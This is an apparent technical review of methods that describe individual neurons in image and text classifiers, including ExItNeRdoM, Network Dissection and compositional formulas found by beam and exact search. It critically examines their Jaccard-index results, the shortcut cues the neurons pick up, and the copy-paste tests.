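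The match also doesn't show that the second network needs five neurons where the first needs one. ExItNeRdoM builds its conditions from decision trees and doesn't check every alternative, so the second network may also have a single neuron that would be enough on its own. Some of the five may also contribute little. Neuron 9's interval, from −1.67 to 3.55, might exclude few images. Mihelčić and colleagues acknowledge that many of their descriptions, and those of the competing algorithms, contain very wide intervals that reveal little about a neuron's role. In an extreme case from one of their ADNI networks, the condition for cognitively normal people requires the output neuron for "cognitively normal" to be between 0 and 0.99. One could measure each neuron's contribution by dropping its condition and recalculating the index.

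The digit 3 gives a weaker match, with an index of 0.70 on the test images and 0.64 on the training images. This time the single neuron is in the second network, and a group of four is in the first. All 3,442 training images that satisfy the three conditions show a 3, but MNIST's training set has 6,131 threes, so the conditions miss almost half of them.

### Four networks that differ only in their random starting weights

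CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images per class. Mihelčić and colleagues trained four copies of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from different random starting weights. Each copy has 512 neurons in its penultimate layer and classifies 87 or 88 percent of the test images correctly. The table shows how many different neurons appear in each network's condition for the five published matches.

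| Class | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Network 4 | Jaccard index: test images | Jaccard index: training images | Share of the class among training images that satisfy all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 4,103 of 4,119 |
| Automobile | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 3,669 of 3,670 |
| Truck | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 3,237 of 3,240 |
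| Horse | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 3,493 of 3,529 |
| Frog | 5 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 2,950 of 2,953 |

For ships, neuron 380 of the first network is between 0.77 and 2.50, neuron 47 of the second is between 0.45 and 2.43, and neuron 85 of the third is above 0.70. The fourth network's condition combines neurons 110, 346 and 404. Of the 4,119 images that satisfy all four conditions, 4,103 show ships, but this is partly because four networks have to agree. The individual neurons are much less selective. An index of 0.63 means that about 6,500 training images satisfy at least one condition, and at most 5,000 of these can be ships, so at least about 1,500 show something else.

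The conditions for automobiles and trucks show how a group of neurons can distinguish two classes when one of its neurons does not. Both conditions use neurons 24 and 477 of the first network. Neuron 24 has nearly the same interval for automobiles (0.30 to 1.56) as for trucks (0.45 to 1.73), while neuron 477 is low for automobiles (0 to 0.78) and mostly higher for trucks (0.60 to 2.55). One plausible reading is that neuron 24 responds to road vehicles and neuron 477 helps to tell the two kinds apart. "Truck" would then describe the pair well but not neuron 24 alone. Mihelčić and colleagues report that some neurons seem to single out one class by themselves, while others respond to several classes and indicate one of them only in combination with other neurons.

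Which pattern a class follows seems to depend on the network. The second network has a single neuron for all five classes, although it has the same design and training data as the others. But these are five examples out of 3,337 that passed a filter for uniform labels, so they don't show how often single neurons suffice.

Other methods look for groups of neurons from the start. Chang, Kwon and Choi, in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, select a subset of neurons that together represent a concept. *What's in the Box?* presents an algorithm that finds rules connecting a set of neurons in one layer to a set in another.

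Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *NEUROLOGIC*, begin with single neurons but then combine them. For each neuron and class they choose the activation threshold with the highest "purity":

purity = share of the class at or above the threshold + share of all other inputs below it

By this measure, which has a maximum of 2, neuron 140 in the first MNIST network would score at least 1.94 for the digit 1 with a threshold of 0.4. Geng and colleagues keep the several purest neurons for each class and write a formula over them, because even these neurons sometimes activate for the wrong class. This seems a sensible compromise, as it leaves open how many neurons a class needs.

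### "Aspx", "wednesday" and "target" in business news

For text, words can serve as readable attributes. Mihelčić and colleagues used BERT, a 2018 language model, after further training it on AG News to sort news articles into four classes (world, sports, business, and science and technology). According to *Deep Learning Based Text Classification* (2020), an academic search engine gathered the articles from more than 2,000 news sources. The dataset has 30,000 training and 1,900 test articles per class, according to TensorFlow's description.

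The attributes are the tf-idf weights of 960 common words. This weight is zero if the word is absent from an article, and it is higher the more often the word appears there and the fewer other articles contain it. One description consists of these two conditions:

- Words: "aspx" has a weight of 0.08 to 0.14, AND "wednesday" 0 to 0.08, AND "target" 0.08 to 0.13.
- Neurons: 381, 421 and 593 are within certain narrow intervals, OR 334, 569 and 666 are.

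The Jaccard index is 0.88 on the test articles and 0.64 on the training articles. Both conditions hold for 57 test articles and 856 training articles, and all 856 are in the business class. Mihelčić and colleagues explain that "aspx" is a web page format and that "target" can mean a deadline or a goal. They call the three words "a reasonable fit for an article discussing business".

The pattern may have a different explanation, because some of the articles contain leftover web page code. In Hugging Face's *ray summit classy*, a public sample of AG News, a Reuters story about the telecoms company Nortel includes the code for a link to Nortel's stock quote. The address of the quote page includes "aspx", and "target" is an HTML keyword that sets where a link opens. After the link, the story continues with "said on Wednesday". A General Electric story in the same sample and a story about the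 chocolate maker Hershey in Hugging Face's *test dataset* have the same kind of link, and both are labelled "business".

The words "aspx" and "target" appear together because they are parts of the same link, which Reuters put after company names, so "target" here doesn't mean a goal. "Wednesday" probably contributes little, because its interval starts at zero and so includes articles without the word. The General Electric and Hershey stories, for example, mention Friday and Thursday instead.

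The formula thus reflects how the articles were collected, but the neurons may still respond to the link. BERT could have learned that the link reliably indicates business news, much as an X-ray model could learn a hospital's markings. Or the link might have no effect, and the neurons might respond to something else that Reuters company reports share, such as their wording. The fit on the test articles is fairly good evidence that the neurons distinguish these articles from other business news, which also mentions companies and profits, but it can't show which feature they respond to.

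Editing the articles would help settle this. One could delete the link from the Nortel story and check whether the neurons leave their intervals, or add a link to a sports report and check whether they enter them. Geng and colleagues run a similar test on another language model, masking a keyword to see whether a neuron's activation falls below its threshold. Mihelčić and colleagues do not run such a test on BERT.

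These neurons can't be how BERT recognises business news in general, because the description covers only about 3 percent of the business articles. Showing what a network relies on requires an intervention. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) intervene on patterns across a whole layer instead of single neurons. They group similar patterns in the last layer, then remove the direction that corresponds to an input's group. On AG News, this changed the confidence of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, by 0.73 on average, but that of the larger Llama 2 by only 0.03. The effect on RoBERTa shows that the model used the pattern, though the effect is not surprising, because removing a whole direction from a classifier's last layer is a drastic change.

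### How many neurons have a description

ExItNeRdoM finds a description for most of the neurons in these networks. The table also includes a network that classifies breast tumours as benign or malignant from 30 measurements.

| Network | Described in terms of | Inputs | Neurons described alone | Average Jaccard index | Descriptions with an index of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks, MNIST | Each other's neurons | 5,000 | 681 of 768 | 0.48 | 12,332 of 100,043 |
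| Four ResNets, CIFAR-10 | Each other's neurons | 5,000 | 1,438 of 2,048 | 0.39 | 1,901 of 184,380 |
| BERT and a smaller BERT, AG News | Each other's neurons | 7,600 | 1,020 of 1,024 | 0.78 | Over 20,000 of 317,284 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | Pixels | 10,000 | 99 of 100 | 0.78 | Over 20,000 of 314,473 |
| BERT, AG News | Words | 7,060 | 612 of 768 | 0.76 | 15,454 of 18,235 |
| Breast cancer network | Tumour measurements | 170 | 51 of 64 | 0.77 | 184 of 366 |

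The thresholds are the same as for ADNI, so a neuron can count as described even if its best match has a Jaccard index of only 0.3. The averages include descriptions of groups, so they don't indicate how well the single-neuron descriptions fit. For the ResNets, the average of 0.39 is close to the minimum, and only about 1 percent of the descriptions reach 0.7.

Only the last two rows use attributes that a person could easily read. In the fully connected MNIST network, a neuron's description is a list of brightness ranges for individual pixels. So "99 of 100 neurons described" means only that the algorithm found a statistical match for 99 neurons, whether or not anyone understands what they do.

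Chance overlap between common conditions may also explain much of the high averages in the lower rows. If two unrelated conditions each hold for a share p of the inputs, their expected Jaccard index is p/(2 − p), or 0.74 for p = 0.85. With 7,060 articles, an overlap just large enough for a p-value of 0.01 would raise the index to about 0.76, which is also the average for BERT and words. Many word conditions could be this common, because any interval that starts at zero includes all the articles without the word.

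Mihelčić and colleagues don't report how common the conditions are, but the results of their filter give some indication. The filter keeps descriptions that cover at most half the data, cover some classes more than others and have an index above 0.6 on the training data. It kept 24,490 of the 100,043 descriptions for the three MNIST networks, but only two of the 18,235 for BERT and words, both of which involve the leftover link.

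Still, the coverage is much better than with the older redescription algorithms. A general version of CLUS-RM described only 5 of BERT's 768 neurons individually in terms of words, and ReReMi found no descriptions at all.

### Trained and random networks

To test whether the matches depend on training, Mihelčić and colleagues compared ten pairs of trained networks with the same ten pairs before training, when their weights were still random. They did this for ADNI, the breast cancer data and CIFAR-10. ExItNeRdoM matched the penultimate layers of the two networks in each pair with a minimum Jaccard index of 0.8, much stricter than the 0.3 in the table above. The researchers then counted the neurons that had a match.

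Trained pairs had significantly more matched neurons than random pairs on all three datasets, whether the neurons were described alone or in groups. The p-values are all about 0.00009. With ten pairs on each side, the statistical test gives roughly this value when every trained pair has a higher count than every random pair. That was probably the case here, but the paper doesn't report the counts, so the size of the difference is unclear.

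This is good evidence that training makes networks more alike in a way that ExItNeRdoM can detect, but the test only matched neurons with other neurons, so it doesn't show that descriptions in terms of readable attributes depend on training. The description of neuron 9 in the dementia classifier, for example, was not compared with descriptions of untrained neurons. A neuron with random weights still adds up a patient's test results, and those results tend to rise and fall together as dementia progresses, so some random neurons would probably match a range of dementia scores fairly well. Finding out how many would require running the search for clinical descriptions on an untrained network, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends.

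Mihelčić and colleagues also tested whether the number of matched neurons correlates with CKA and SVCCA, two standard measures that express the similarity of two layers as a single number. The correlation was significant in all cases except CKA on CIFAR-10. ExItNeRdoM can also show which neurons correspond and in which activation intervals.

### Predicting the network's output, and the cost

Mihelčić and colleagues repeated the ADNI fidelity test on the breast cancer data. The table gives both sets of results, with ECLAIRE and four other rule-extraction methods for comparison. ECLAIRE and several of the others derive rules from the network's internal layers, whereas the "pedagogical" method uses only the network's inputs and outputs.

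| Method | Fidelity: ADNI | Fidelity: breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| ExItNeRdoM, redescriptions | 0.43 (0.48 without the first hidden layer) | 0.98 |
| ExItNeRdoM, rules | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| ECLAIRE | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| REM-D | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| DeepRED | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Pedagogical | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| REM-T | 0.36 | 0.87 |

The redescriptions had the highest fidelity on the breast cancer data, 0.98, but the comparison favours them because they can include conditions on every layer after the input. The published ADNI examples use the output neurons, which make the network's output easy to predict. One condition for Alzheimer's disease, for instance, is that the output neuron for Alzheimer's is above 0.09. For the 0.98 result, the search also had the predicted labels, though the fidelity was still 0.97 without them. The plain rules, at 0.88, did slightly worse than ECLAIRE.

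A set of rules can have high fidelity and still be hard to read. In a later comparison by Geng and colleagues, ECLAIRE needed 392 clauses on average to reach 87 percent fidelity on a dataset called MAGIC. Their own method reached 91 percent with six clauses.

ExItNeRdoM is also slow. The longest run, on the four ResNets, took 14 days with 30 parallel threads on a 48-core server, even though Mihelčić and colleagues reduced the data to 5,000 images and kept fewer candidates in memory. They estimate that shallower trees and fewer restarts would make it at least five times faster. In their scaling experiments, the time grew at most with the square of the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons could take up to a hundred times as long. For very large language models, they suggest choosing a subset of neurons to describe.

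## A scene classifier: logical formulas for the highest activations

To describe image neurons in readable terms, researchers need images with more detailed labels than CIFAR-10's single class per image. A large dataset with labels for individual pixels has existed since 2017, so researchers can identify which part of an image activates a neuron.

### Network Dissection: one attribute per neuron

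*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) merged five labelled image collections into a probing dataset called Broden. Its attributes include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts and 11 colours, as well as materials and textures. One pixel can have several attributes, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

For each neuron, the method has four steps:

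1. Record the neuron's map of activations for every image.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image, filling in values between the original positions, and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Calculate the Jaccard index between the marked pixels and the pixels of each attribute, over the whole dataset, and choose the attribute with the highest index.

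Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its index exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since an attribute that covers as many pixels as the neuron's top interval needs to share only about 8 percent of them to reach it. It is still far above chance, because two unrelated conditions that each cover 0.5 percent of the pixels have an expected index of about 0.0025. The threshold is a convention, and other values changed how many neurons counted as detectors but not how the networks ranked.

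To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people 15 images with a neuron's most active regions highlighted and asked whether a phrase described most of them. They tested AlexNet, an early image network they had trained to recognise scenes. In its last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 neurons had a human-written description that raters agreed with. For these neurons, raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, while a second group accepted 91 percent of the human-written ones. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent, because Broden has few labels for the simple patterns that activate early neurons. An automatic label can't include an attribute missing from the dataset. The raters also saw only the strongest examples, so their approval doesn't show that other instances of the attribute activate the neuron.

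To test whether it makes sense to describe single neurons, Bau and colleagues also checked whether weighted mixtures of a layer's neurons match attributes equally well. They applied a random rotation to the activations of the 256 neurons, which replaced each neuron with a mixture of all of them. The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could reverse it and the network would classify exactly as before. But the number of different attributes with a detector fell by 80 percent, which is good evidence that attributes line up with individual neurons in this layer. The rotation is a better control than a random network because the mixtures carry the same information as the neurons.

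### Beam search

A single attribute can be misleading. Network Dissection labels neuron 106 of a scene classifier "bullring", but Mu and Andreas found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general. The classifier is a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 types of scene. Mu and Andreas describe the 512 neurons in its final convolutional layer, using images from Broden.

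The method keeps the 0.5 percent threshold and the Jaccard index but searches over logical formulas instead of single attributes. With 1,105 attributes, there are about 5 × 10³⁴ formulas of length ten, even if attributes are only added from left to right and never repeated.

Nobody can check that many, so Mu and Andreas use beam search, which keeps only a few of the best partial formulas at each step. Their beam has a width of ten:

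1. Calculate the index of every single attribute and keep the ten best.
2. Join each of these ten with every attribute, using OR, AND and AND NOT. This gives about 33,000 new formulas. Keep the ten with the highest index.
3. Repeat step 2 until the formulas reach the maximum length, then choose the best one.

For formulas of length ten, this means checking about 300,000 candidates. The formula for neuron 483 grows from "water" to "water OR river" and then to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The neuron seems to respond to water that is green, brown or grey.

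### What the longer formulas add

The average index over all neurons rises from 0.059 for single attributes to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten attributes, and barely rises for longer formulas. The table shows five neurons.

| Neuron | Best single attribute | Formula of length three | Jaccard index at lengths 1, 3 and 10 | Mu and Andreas's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 106 | bullring | bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court | 0.05, 0.12, 0.17 | sports fields |
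| 3 | auditorium | auditorium OR movie theater OR indoor theater | 0.094, 0.177, 0.230 | screens |
| 21 | bookcase | bookcase OR fire station OR book | 0.063, 0.098, 0.116 | bookcases and fire stations (polysemantic) |
| 0 | reception | reception OR work surface OR bar | 0.075, 0.106, 0.107 | bars and surfaces |
| 32 | red | fire station OR bullring OR boxing ring | 0.045, 0.058, 0.069 | red things |

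The longer formulas clearly help for neurons 106 and 3. For neuron 0, the clauses after the third raise the index by only 0.001, so they add almost nothing. A higher index also doesn't always mean a better description. For neuron 32, "red" is probably the right description, but the search replaces it with a list of places that are often red, and a reader has to work out what they have in common.

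Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 neurons and judged 88 of them (69 percent) to have learned a meaningful combination of attributes. The other 40 (31 percent) were polysemantic. They divided the 88 as follows:

- 50 neurons have formulas whose attributes are related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
- 28 respond to something visually coherent that the words don't reveal. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, describes a neuron for vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.
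- 10 respond to a narrower version of an attribute, like the non-blue water of neuron 483.

These shares depend on the researchers' judgement. "Vertical rails" is an interpretation of a formula that looks as miscellaneous as "bookcase OR fire station OR book", and another person might have classified the formulas differently.

Mu and Andreas also found that neurons share longer formulas less often. With single attributes, "pool table" is the best label for 15 neurons, and only 42 percent of the labels in use belong to just one neuron. At length three, 97 percent of the formulas are unique, and at length ten all of them are. They conclude that the neurons are more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. The uniqueness of the formulas is weak evidence for this, because there are so many possible formulas that two neurons with very similar functions would probably get slightly different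 ones.

Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, object to using the Jaccard index both to select formulas and to measure their quality, because this inherently favors longer formulas. They instead propose detection accuracy, which is the share of images where the neuron's top interval overlaps with the formula's pixels, out of all images in which the formula is true somewhere. Formulas of length three beat single attributes for 99.8 percent of the ResNet-18 neurons by the Jaccard index, but for only 43 percent by detection accuracy, with single attributes better for 56 percent.

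The objection is sound, but detection accuracy has the opposite bias. If attributes A and B never occur in the same image, the score of "A OR B" is a weighted average of their separate scores, so it can't exceed the higher of the two. The measure also doesn't account for anything else that activates the neuron. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose among the formulas in the beam, 438 of the 512 neurons received a single attribute, but one attribute can't adequately describe a neuron that responds to both bookcases and fire stations. The measure worked better when they used it only to decide when to stop the search. In that case, 245 neurons received a single attribute and the rest received formulas of various lengths.

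### Neurons that follow word cues

Mu and Andreas's second network takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. It was trained on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. They describe neurons in its last hidden layer, which has 1,024 neurons, using 10,000 other pairs as the probing dataset. They leave out neurons active for fewer than 500 of these pairs.

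Each attribute describes a whole sentence pair, for example that the second sentence contains "sleeping", that the first contains a noun, or that the two share more than 75 percent of their words. The attributes cover the 2,000 most common words. Mu and Andreas also add an operator, NEIGHBORS, which is true if a sentence contains any of the five words closest in meaning to a given word.

Many of the formulas turn out to be crude rules about words:

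- Neuron 15 is active when the second sentence contains "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" or "sits" and the first doesn't contain "sits" (Jaccard index 0.239). It contributes to the answer "contradiction".
- Neuron 870 tends to be active when "man" occurs in the first sentence but not in the second (0.123). It also contributes to "contradiction".
- Neuron 99 tends to be active when the sentences share most of their words (0.118). It contributes to "follows".

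None of these rules is logically valid, since a sentence doesn't contradict another just because it mentions sitting. But they often give the right answer on SNLI. Earlier research had found that "nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in this dataset. The formulas show that individual neurons respond to such cues.

A high index is less meaningful here than for the images. Neuron 473 has an index of 0.586, yet Mu and Andreas call its function unclear. Its formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second doesn't contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which must apply to most pairs. As with the common word conditions for BERT, such a broad formula can get a high index by chance if the neuron is often active. This problem doesn't arise for the image neurons because each top interval contains only 0.5 percent of the pixels.

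### Are neurons with good descriptions better for accuracy?

For each neuron, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs that put the neuron in its interval, then correlated this accuracy with the neuron's Jaccard index. The scene classifier tended to be more accurate when neurons with a higher index were active (r = 0.31), while the sentence-pair network tended to be less accurate (r = −0.60).

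Their explanation is that the result depends on the attributes available. Recognising a scene requires objects and parts, so a neuron that matches them well is probably useful. A neuron that closely matches single words is probably following a shortcut, because single words are too simple to determine whether one sentence follows from another. This seems plausible, and it means that a neuron that can be described isn't necessarily useful.

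However, part of the negative correlation could have another cause. The sentence-pair neurons differ in how often they are active, and those active more often, such as neuron 473, can reach a high index more easily. If the network also happens to be less accurate on the inputs that activate these neurons, the correlation would be negative whether or not they follow shortcuts. Mu and Andreas don't report a correction for this. For the images, they set every neuron's interval to the same size, so the problem doesn't arise, but the correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy.

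### Copy-paste tests

If a formula is right, we should be able to use it to change the network's answer. Both networks have only one layer of weights after the neurons under study, so Mu and Andreas could see how much each neuron adds to each class. They looked for neurons with a surprising formula and a large weight for a class, then edited an input by hand to activate or deactivate the neuron.

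In the scene classifier, the neuron for non-blue water contributes to the class "swimming hole". Colouring the water blue in a picture of a swimming hole changed the prediction to "grotto". The formula implied that this edit would make "swimming hole" less likely, but not which class would replace it. Another neuron contributes to "clean room" but also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". Adding a cradle to a picture of a street changed the prediction to "fire escape", presumably through the neuron for vertical rails.

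They then gave the edited pictures to three other networks trained on Places365. The blue water had the same effect on many of them, so the training images probably have a bias that any network could learn. The igloo did not have the same effect on all of them, which suggests a quirk of this ResNet-18.

The word cues also caused wrong answers. In one original pair, the first sentence describes women preparing a meal in a kitchen and the second is "The ladies are cooking". The network correctly answered that the second follows from the first. Mu and Andreas then changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The right answer became "neither", since other people might be cooking too, but the network answered "contradiction", as the formula for its "nobody" neuron implied. Adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women sitting around a table had the same effect, through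 a neuron for words related to couches.

These tests are more convincing than a high index, because an edit based on a formula that fitted the data by accident would be unlikely to work. But they change the input rather than the neuron, and an igloo affects many neurons at once, so the prediction might have changed even if this neuron had stayed the same. One could check by pasting in the igloo, holding the neuron at its original activation and seeing whether the prediction returns to "corridor". Mu and Andreas warn against treating their descriptions as causal proof.

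Mu and Andreas also chose the examples by hand and gave no success rate. When they varied the size and position of the pasted object, the igloo worked quite reliably and the cradle less so. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes such earlier tests, including Mu and Andreas's, as proofs of concept that needed human trial and error.

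Casper and colleagues automated the search for patches to paste, using a different network, an object classifier, and reported how often pasting works. For pairs of classes that the network tends to confuse, about 7 percent of the selected patches changed the prediction to the intended class in at least half of the images. For unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic objects, only one patch in 1,000 did. An edit that works on one picture may therefore fail on most others. Mu and Andreas's examples don't show how often their formulas would predict the outcome.

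### Does beam search miss better formulas?

Beam search can miss the best formula because it discards partial formulas that would only become useful later. For neuron 56 of the ResNet-18, the best formula of up to three attributes is "(table OR chair) AND dining room", with an index of 0.051. To find it, the search has to keep "table OR chair" after the second step, but this partial formula includes tables and chairs in every kind of room, so it probably scores badly until "AND dining room" excludes the other rooms. Beam search instead finds "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", with an index of 0.045.

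La Rosa and Gilpin developed a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula. They released it in November 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. The search rules out large groups of formulas without checking each one. For any partial formula, it calculates a lower and an upper bound on the index that its extensions can reach. If one partial formula's upper bound is below another's lower bound, the search can discard the first and all its extensions.

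The bounds use a different way of writing the Jaccard index:

index = pixels in both supports / (pixels in the interval + pixels of the formula outside the interval)

The size of the interval is fixed, so the search only needs to estimate how many of each formula's pixels fall inside the interval and how many fall outside. La Rosa and Gilpin count pixels with a single attribute separately from pixels with several. Attributes can't overlap on single-attribute pixels, so the effect of OR, AND or AND NOT on these pixels is known exactly. For pixels with several attributes, the search considers the best and worst cases.

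The slides of La Rosa and Gilpin give an example with the attributes "dog" and "white":

| | Single-label pixels inside the interval | Single-label pixels outside | Multi-label pixels inside | Multi-label pixels outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| white | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| dog OR white | 1 | 2 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 2 |

The multi-label pixels of "dog" and "white" could be the same or different, which gives the ranges in the last row. If the interval contains five pixels, the index of "dog OR white" is at least (1 + 2) / (5 + 2 + 2) = 0.33 and at most (1 + 4) / (5 + 2 + 1) = 0.63. The search bounds longer formulas that begin with "dog OR white" by adding the largest contribution that further attributes could make.

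The search always continues with the partial formula that has the highest upper bound. It first calculates a rough bound from totals for the whole dataset, and only for promising candidates does it calculate a tighter one image by image. Since an upper bound is never too low, the search can't discard the best formula.

La Rosa and Gilpin measured the average time per neuron for 50 neurons of the ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three attributes and a beam width of five:

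| Probing dataset | Attributes | Exact search | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with their bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlaps | 0.08 seconds | 2.8 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| ADE20K | 847, no overlaps | 91 seconds | 450 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Broden | 1,198, many overlaps | 5,768 seconds | 5,929 seconds | 123 seconds |

On Broden, the exact search takes about an hour and a half per neuron, roughly as long as ordinary beam search. It estimates bounds for more than 100 million formulas, then calculates the exact index of only 47 on average. At this speed, all 512 neurons would take about 34 days on one machine.

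La Rosa and Gilpin estimate that checking every formula would take 400 million hours at 0.005 seconds each. This seems far too high, because their own expression for the number of formulas gives about 15 billion, which would take around 21,000 hours. That is still impractical, at nearly two and a half years per neuron.

### How often the earlier formulas were not optimal

The next table compares the formulas found by beam search with the optimal ones on Broden. La Rosa and Gilpin count a formula as non-optimal if it differs from the optimal one, even if both have the same index, so the third column gives the share with a lower index. The averages cover only the neurons for which the two searches find different formulas.

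| Network | Non-optimal formulas | Formulas with a lower index | Average index, beam search | Average index, exact search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 7% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 28% | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| EfficientViT | 26% | 24% | not given | not given |

Beam search thus usually finds the best formula for the ResNet-18. When it doesn't, the loss in the index is small, but the formula's meaning can change more. For example, Mu and Andreas describe neuron 30 as responding to porches, based on a formula that begins "balcony interior OR dinette OR control tower". The optimal formula, "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", raises the index from 0.088 to 0.100 and suggests that dining tables matter as much as balconies.

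Readers can also draw different conclusions from two formulas with the same index. For one neuron, beam search finds "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The dataset contains no ball pits in dining rooms, so it can't show whether the neuron responds to them, but a reader might conclude from this formula that it doesn't. The exact search finds "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which is true of the same pixels but excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

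Mu and Andreas used a beam twice as wide, so the figures may overstate the problem for their results. For neuron 39, for example, beam search with a width of five finds "(bed AND NOT black) OR pillow", whereas the optimum is "pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool". Mu and Andreas had already found this formula in 2020.

The guarantee covers only formulas of up to three attributes, joined from left to right without repeats. It doesn't cover Mu and Andreas's formulas of length ten, or a formula such as "(A AND B) OR (C AND D)". The exact search also slows down when no formula fits well or when few inputs have just one attribute, as with the sentence pairs.

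### Why the overlap stays low

Even the optimal formulas fit poorly, so a better search can't fix the problem, at least not with three attributes. For DenseNet-161, the average optimum in the table is 0.041, barely above Bau and colleagues' threshold for a detector, and the best possible formula for one of its neurons reaches only 0.0125. Even at the ResNet-18's 0.077, a formula that covers as many pixels as the interval is true of only 14 percent of the interval's pixels.

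Some of the mismatch comes from how the method compares pixels. The enlarged activation maps are too blurry to follow the outline of an object. Scene labels cover whole images, so if a neuron is active in a fifth of the pixels in every bullring picture and nowhere else, "bullring" has an index of only 0.2, although it describes the neuron perfectly. A good description can therefore have a low index, and pixel scores aren't comparable with the 0.83 for neuron 9 in the dementia classifier, where each input was a whole patient.

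The rest may reflect real gaps in the descriptions. A polysemantic neuron may respond to more things than three attributes can cover, and Broden has no label for things like vertical rails. Later researchers have tried to solve the problem of missing labels with larger vocabularies.

The choice of interval also limits the index. A common attribute such as "wall" could easily cover 5 percent of all pixels. Even if the neuron's entire top interval fell on walls, the index couldn't exceed 0.5/5, or 0.1, because the interval would leave out at least nine tenths of the wall pixels. The neuron may well be active on those pixels too, only less strongly, but a description of the top interval alone can't show whether it is.

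## Scene classifiers: formulas for low, middle and high activations

In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco aim to describe a neuron's whole range of activations instead of only the highest 0.5 percent. They divide each neuron's activations into five intervals and search for a formula to describe each one. They mainly use the same ResNet-18 as Mu and Andreas. Their main probing dataset is the ADE20K part of Broden, which has labels for colours, objects and whole scenes.

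### Moving the threshold changes which attributes win

La Rosa and colleagues first tested how much the choice of interval matters. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, they repeated Mu and Andreas's search on larger and larger intervals of the highest activations, from the top 0.5 percent to the top 50 percent. They then did the same starting from the lowest activations above zero. As the intervals grew, colours appeared more often in the formulas and objects less often. They concluded that neurons respond to different things at different levels of activation.

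The size of the interval could explain much of this. Suppose a small object covers 0.5 percent of all pixels and a colour covers 15 percent. The table compares the highest index the object could reach with the index expected for the colour if it is unrelated to the neuron.

| Share of pixels in the interval | Small object, best possible index | Unrelated colour, expected index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 0.005 |
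| 20% | 0.025 | 0.09 |

With the larger interval, an irrelevant colour scores higher than an object that always activates the neuron. La Rosa and colleagues rejected an explanation based on size, because colours and objects cover similar areas on average but respond to the threshold in opposite ways. However, the index adds up pixels over the whole dataset, so the number of images containing the attribute also matters. La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), notes that colours are the most frequent attributes.

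The paper's better argument is that intervals of equal size at the bottom and top of the range give different mixes of attributes, which interval size can't explain. This shows that low and high activations occur on different kinds of pixels, but it doesn't show that the low ones represent anything in particular.

### From activations to five formulas

The method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, has four steps for each neuron:

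1. Record the neuron's activations on the probing dataset and sort the non-zero ones into five clusters with K-means. This standard algorithm places five centres, assigns each activation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its activations, and repeats until little changes.
2. Turn each cluster into an interval by taking its lowest and highest activation as the bounds.
3. For each interval, mark the pixels whose activation lies between the two bounds.
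4. For each interval, run a beam search for the formula of up to three attributes with the highest Jaccard index.

If the only interval runs from the 0.5 percent threshold upwards, the method is the same as Mu and Andreas's. Pixels where a ReLU neuron is completely inactive belong to no interval, so they get no description.

### MMESH: ruling out formulas cheaply

Mu and Andreas's search took more than an hour per neuron on the researchers' workstation, so five intervals would have taken at least five hours. Most of this time goes into comparing each candidate formula with the neuron's activations pixel by pixel. La Rosa and colleagues avoid most of these comparisons with a heuristic called MMESH (Min-Max Extension per Sample Heuristic), which quickly estimates the highest index a formula could have. If this estimate is too low for the formula to enter the beam, the search can skip the exact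 calculation.

For each image, MMESH uses four pieces of information about an attribute: the number of pixels it covers, the number of those pixels in the interval, the smallest rectangle that encloses its region, and the largest rectangle that fits inside that region. For "A OR B", it combines the smallest region the two attributes could jointly cover and their largest possible overlap with the interval.

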